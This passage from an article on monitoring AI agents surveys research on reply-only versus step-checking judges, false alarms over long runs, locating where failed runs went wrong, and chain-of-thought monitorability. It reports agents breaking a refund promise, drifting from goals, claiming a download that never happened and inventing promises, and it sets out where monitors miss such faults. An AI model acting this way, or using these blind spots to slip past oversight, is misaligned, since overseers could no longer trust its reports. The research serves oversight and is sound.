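Anyone would notice the message to the FBI, but the run had gone wrong much earlier. An observer could have caught the first error by checking the tool results to see whether the goods had arrived, as the agent believed. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain them.

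Later models earn much more. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of business, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in early 2026. But in one run it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. A monitor given only the bank balance would have rated that run highly, and one given only the message to the customer would have rated the message as polite and helpful.

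An agent can also drift from its goal without any breakdown. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market and then pressured them towards a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure, but many of them drifted when they took over a run in which a weaker agent had already drifted. This resembles the effect of wrong solutions in a prefix, and it matters wherever one agent hands work to another.

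### Checking the steps instead of the reply

Many developers check an agent by giving a second model, often called a judge, the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how much such a judge can detect, using a simulated customer-support desk. The correct procedure there has six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. A script produced correct runs, and a program inserted one fault into each of 300 copies. The judges read these faulty copies along with 100 clean runs.

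Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, then send the same reply as in the clean run. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect this fault. Yet the reply-only judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2024, had a recall of 34–76% on these four types.

It achieved this by flagging many sound replies. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, so it also flagged most of the faulty runs that ended with the same replies. To correct for this, Mohammadi subtracted the share of clean originals that the judge flagged from the share of faulty copies. The same model also judged the runs with every step visible and an instruction to check each one:

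| Fault | Reply only: recall | After subtraction | Every step: recall | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right refund or escalation | 43% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Reply unchanged, wrong refund or escalation | 73% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Agent stopped early | 100% | 66 points | 96% | 96 points |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 16 points | 18% | 18 points |

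The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, its recall on those faults fell to 20–26%. A recall figure on its own can be almost meaningless. An 8-billion-parameter judge in the same study had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

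The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it was shown. When the 14-billion-parameter judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check. But it caught only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

Even when it could see every step, the judge rarely checked the reply. In one run, the agent's reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and reported a confidence of 0.92. The program used four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but it caught only one of the 42 runs that contained one of the other three. A majority vote of three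 readings did not help, because in most of the missed cases the judge missed the invented sentence in all three.

A separate check that lists each claim in the reply and looks for a tool result to support it might catch such promises, but Mohammadi did not test one. For the refund in *Vending-Bench 2*, the monitor would also have to detect that no payment was made, and both people and models are poor at noticing omissions.

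The inserted faults were also tidier than real ones. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model act as the support-desk agent in 60 runs, and simple rules found faults in 13 of them. In all 13, the agent had stopped early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 when the program had inserted the early stop. It missed runs in which the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the rules. The numbers are small and the model was judging its own work, but these results are a reason not to rely on the perfect scores for inserted faults.

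### False alarms in rare and long failures

Three-quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test were faulty. If only 5% were, 1,000 runs would include 50 faulty ones and 950 sound ones. At its measured rates, the reply-only judge would flag about 31 of the faulty runs and 314 of the sound ones. Its precision would be 0.09, so about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate its precision would be only 0.55, rather than the 1.0 it would have with no false alarms. The runs were also only six steps long. If the chance of a false alarm were the same at every step, a 3.6% chance over six steps would grow to 71% over 200. The result is encouraging for short tasks but is weak evidence about long ones.

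More generally, if a monitor wrongly flags a sound step with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a sound run of n steps at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a monitor checks each step of a 200-step run and has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance that it flags a sound run is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty and the monitor catches them all, it also flags about 823 sound runs. Its precision is then under 6%, compared with 5% for picking runs at random. To flag only 5% of the sound runs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900.

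Real false alarms are not independent. A monitor that misinterprets one tool may flag every call to it in the same run and flag nothing in other runs, so the share of sound runs flagged would be lower than 87%.

A second check of each flag would help if its mistakes differed from the monitor's. If it dismissed 19 of every 20 false alarms, the false-alarm rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.05%, and the monitor would flag about 10% of sound 200-step runs. Asking the same model again is unlikely to help this much, because many of its mistakes recur. Requiring the monitor to quote the tool result that contradicts the agent is more promising, since a person or a simple program can confirm the quotation.

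### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once a run is known to have failed, the next task is to find where it went wrong. *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Later errors can easily distract from the decisive one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this benchmark in which a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent then makes several failed attempts to recover, which look worse than the click that caused them.

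Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, try to avoid this by first having a model describe how the task should go, without seeing the agent's steps. The model then looks for departures from that description, traces which later steps depend on them, and asks whether correcting each one would have produced the right answer. The table shows how often each method named exactly the marked step:

| Method | Automatically built teams | Hand-built systems |
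|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 21.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| *FALAT*, best results | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, best results | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Runs by automatically built teams have at most ten steps, so their scores are easier to achieve. Runs by hand-built systems are much longer. The *FALAT* method came within five steps of the marked step in up to 53% of these longer runs, which could still save a person a lot of reading.

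Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use hidden states from a separate open model that reads the finished run, so an observer can use the method without access to the agent's own model. The method appears to beat *FALAT* on hand-built systems, but the lead is too small to mean much because the test included only about 29 runs from such systems.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool results more directly. A model uses the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far to write rules that each step should satisfy. A program or another model checks the steps against these rules and records every violation with the evidence. In one run, a shopping agent told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and a check that counted the options in the tool's response showed that the number was wrong. After the checks, a judge reads the run and the list of violations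 and identifies the first failure that the agent did not recover from.

The researchers tested this on 170 failed runs, which people had taken 20–24 minutes each to label. GPT-5 was the judge in both columns:

| Source of the runs | Median steps | Run alone | Run and violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
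| Mixed tasks from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The list of violations helped the judge most in retail support, where runs were long and there was a written policy to check against. It helped little with web and file tasks, although those runs were about as long. In one such run, an agent falsely claimed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work around the file. The list directed the judge to a blocked request much later, at step 51, which was a real violation but a consequence of the earlier false claim.

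The most common first unrecoverable failure was misreading a tool's output, which accounted for about 31% of the 170 runs. Invented information accounted for another 10%. An observer may be able to catch both by comparing what the agent wrote with the tool results.

All these location scores depend on the human labels being right, but Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Broke the System?* that annotators often disagree about where a run failed. Barke and colleagues describe a *Who&When* run in which the agent recovered from the marked error by switching tools, then failed because it later made something up.

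### Restarting failed runs

Labels come from reading, and a reader can't know what the agent would have done after a different step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by restarting failed runs from different points. The runs were attempts at software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair with automatic tests. The agent was based on Qwen3.6-27B, with its written thinking switched off, and could take up to 100 steps.

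To restart a run after step t, a program rebuilt the agent's files exactly as they had been at that point, gave the agent its own history and let it continue with fresh randomness. The share of these continuations that succeeded estimates the run's remaining chance of success:

V(t) = probability of success, given the first t steps and the steps still allowed

The cost of a step is the fall in this chance, V(t − 1) − V(t). In a failed run the chance ends at zero, so the costs of all the steps add up to the chance at the start. An invented example shows how this works:

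| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | – |
| 1. Searches for the faulty code | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Opens the wrong file and settles on it | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3. Edits that file | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4. Runs a test, which fails | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5. Submits the repair | 0 | 0.05 |

Step 2 accounts for 80% of the loss, although a reader would probably point to the edit or the failed test. In one of the real runs, a file search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong part of the program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it, none of 32 did.

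Agreement among continuations sampled from the current prefix is weak evidence of truth. Here, the software tests determine whether each continuation succeeds, so a false idea in the prefix lowers the score even if every continuation relies on it.

The researchers ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded in 68% of the runs, solving 77 tasks every time and failing 28 every time. To study where a run lost its chance of success, they needed tasks that the agent could either solve or fail, so they took failed runs from the 21 tasks it had solved two to six times. They could measure 47 of these runs, with an average of 331 continuations each.

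Four OpenAI models then read each run and named the first mistake or answered that there was none. The judges also read ten successful runs without knowing that they had succeeded. A person with a software background and Claude Opus 5.5 read 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones. The last column is an estimate of precision if each reader's rates held for all of this agent's runs, 32% of which failed:

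| Reader | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Human annotator | 23 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 100% |

Ten successful runs are too few for exact rates, and a flag on a successful run can be correct, since the agent may have made a mistake and recovered. But the human annotator flagged only one of these runs, so most of the GPT-6 models' flags on them probably don't mark obvious mistakes. The two models flagged most successful runs as well as nearly every failed one, so their flags barely help predict whether a run will fail.

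The four judges gave 188 answers on the failed runs, and in 26 of them the judge found no mistake. Of the 162 steps they named, 107 (66%) did not lower the measured chance of success. The judges named the decisive step, the one with the largest drop in that chance, in only 7 of the 188 answers. They named an earlier step in 67 and a later one in 88. Of those 88 later steps, 43 came after what the researchers call the point of no return, where they could say with 95% confidence that the remaining chance of success was below 15%.

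These results are less damning than they look. Once a run has passed the point of no return, its chance of success can hardly fall further, so a step labeled after that point will usually show no drop, even if it is a real mistake. The measurements are also noisy. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, a real drop from 0.35 to 0.25 would show up as no drop about a third of the time, though noise can also make a harmless step look harmful.

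The decisive step is also hard to identify. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance wore away gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. In simulations, the researchers' own procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. A fairer measure is how much of the loss falls within one step of the judge's answer. By this measure, the GPT-6 models captured 16% of the loss, compared with 4% for a random step.

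The human annotator was much better at recognising successful runs but not much better at locating the loss. In the 30 failed runs, the annotator named the decisive step twice, an earlier step three times and a later one 18 times, and found no mistake in the other seven. The researchers tested ten of the named steps directly, and five showed no drop. The annotator and Claude named the same step or both found no mistake in 15 of the 30 runs, and neither agreed as often with any of the judges. Agreement between readers is therefore weak evidence that they have found the cause.

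Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, and got similar results. Of the steps the judges named, 63% showed no drop, and they named the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers. However, both agents come from the same model family and did the same kind of work.

### When restarting helps

The measured chances can also show when to abandon a run. A fresh start is worthwhile if its chance of success within the remaining steps is clearly higher than the chance of continuing. The researchers set the restart point at the first step where the advantage was at least ten percentage points. They then calculated how often the agent would succeed on these tasks under different rules:

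| Rule | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never restart | 0.44 |
| Restart at the measured restart point | 0.57 |
| Restart after the decisive step | 0.56 |
| Restart at the point of no return | 0.53 |
| Always restart after step 10 | 0.37 |
| Restart where a judge reports a mistake | 0.36–0.41 |

Following a judge was worse than doing nothing, partly because the judges often restarted runs that would have succeeded. But the comparison is biased towards the measured rules, because the researchers had measured only failed runs and so assumed that these rules would never interrupt a successful one. A practical monitor would sometimes interrupt successful runs.

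A check of the calculation used 240 real restarts from the 30 failed runs that had a restart point, which came after seven steps on average. The agent succeeded in 39% of the restarts, less than the 45% the calculation had predicted but more than the 26% estimated for continuing without a restart.

Few people would pay for hundreds of continuations to check a single run, and the method also needs an automatic test of success and an environment that a program can rebuild. Even in this study, the researchers could not exactly reproduce about a quarter of the runs they tried to replay. The measurements are more useful for testing monitors than for everyday oversight. A monitor that predicted the remaining chance of success could be scored against them rather than against another reader's opinion.

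### When the damage comes before the flag

In Shen's study, the decisive step typically came a little over a quarter of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit, and the agent was usually reading something at that step. The point of no return followed a median of six steps later. The judges named edits disproportionately often because a wrong idea becomes visible in an edit, but by then the agent may already have lost most of its chance of success.

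A late flag on a coding agent may waste only some computing time, because a developer can discard the repair. The support desk in Mohammadi's test paid refunds as soon as the agent asked, whether or not the agent had checked eligibility, so a judge that read the finished run could flag an unchecked refund only after the money had gone. In the bridge example, a monitor that compared the draft email with the minutes would prevent the mistake. If it made the comparison an hour later, the email would already have been sent and someone would have to apologize.

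It makes sense to put the strictest checks immediately before actions that are hard to undo, which also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. If a 200-step run contains five such actions and the monitor wrongly objects to 1% of them, it will interrupt about 5% of sound runs, compared with 87% if it could interrupt at every step. But these checks won't save a run that went wrong unnoticed while the agent was reading, so lighter monitoring of the other steps still helps in deciding when to restart.

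### When the reasoning isn't in the text

A monitor has to rely on the agent's written reasoning to catch a wrong idea before the agent acts on it, but that reasoning may not show how the model reached its decision. The text contains the tokens the model chose but not the computation behind each choice, and training that checks only the final answer doesn't reward the model for describing that computation accurately.

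*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had led to it.

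Written reasoning is still useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods but warned that this might not remain possible.

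*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, late 2026) supports that warning. It reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models before release, and concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write out difficult reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

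OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, to the ability to do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Later training can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) described such control as low in the leading models. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

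This affects some methods of detecting drift more than others. If a model solves a problem without written working, a step checker has no steps to check, and an observer has to test the answer or resample it. Comparing an agent's email with the minutes works as well as before, because the check doesn't depend on how the model came to write that the council had approved the money. The loss would be most serious in runs like Shen's, where the agent usually went wrong while reading. If the agent doesn't write down what it concluded from a file, a misreading may not be visible until the agent acts on it.
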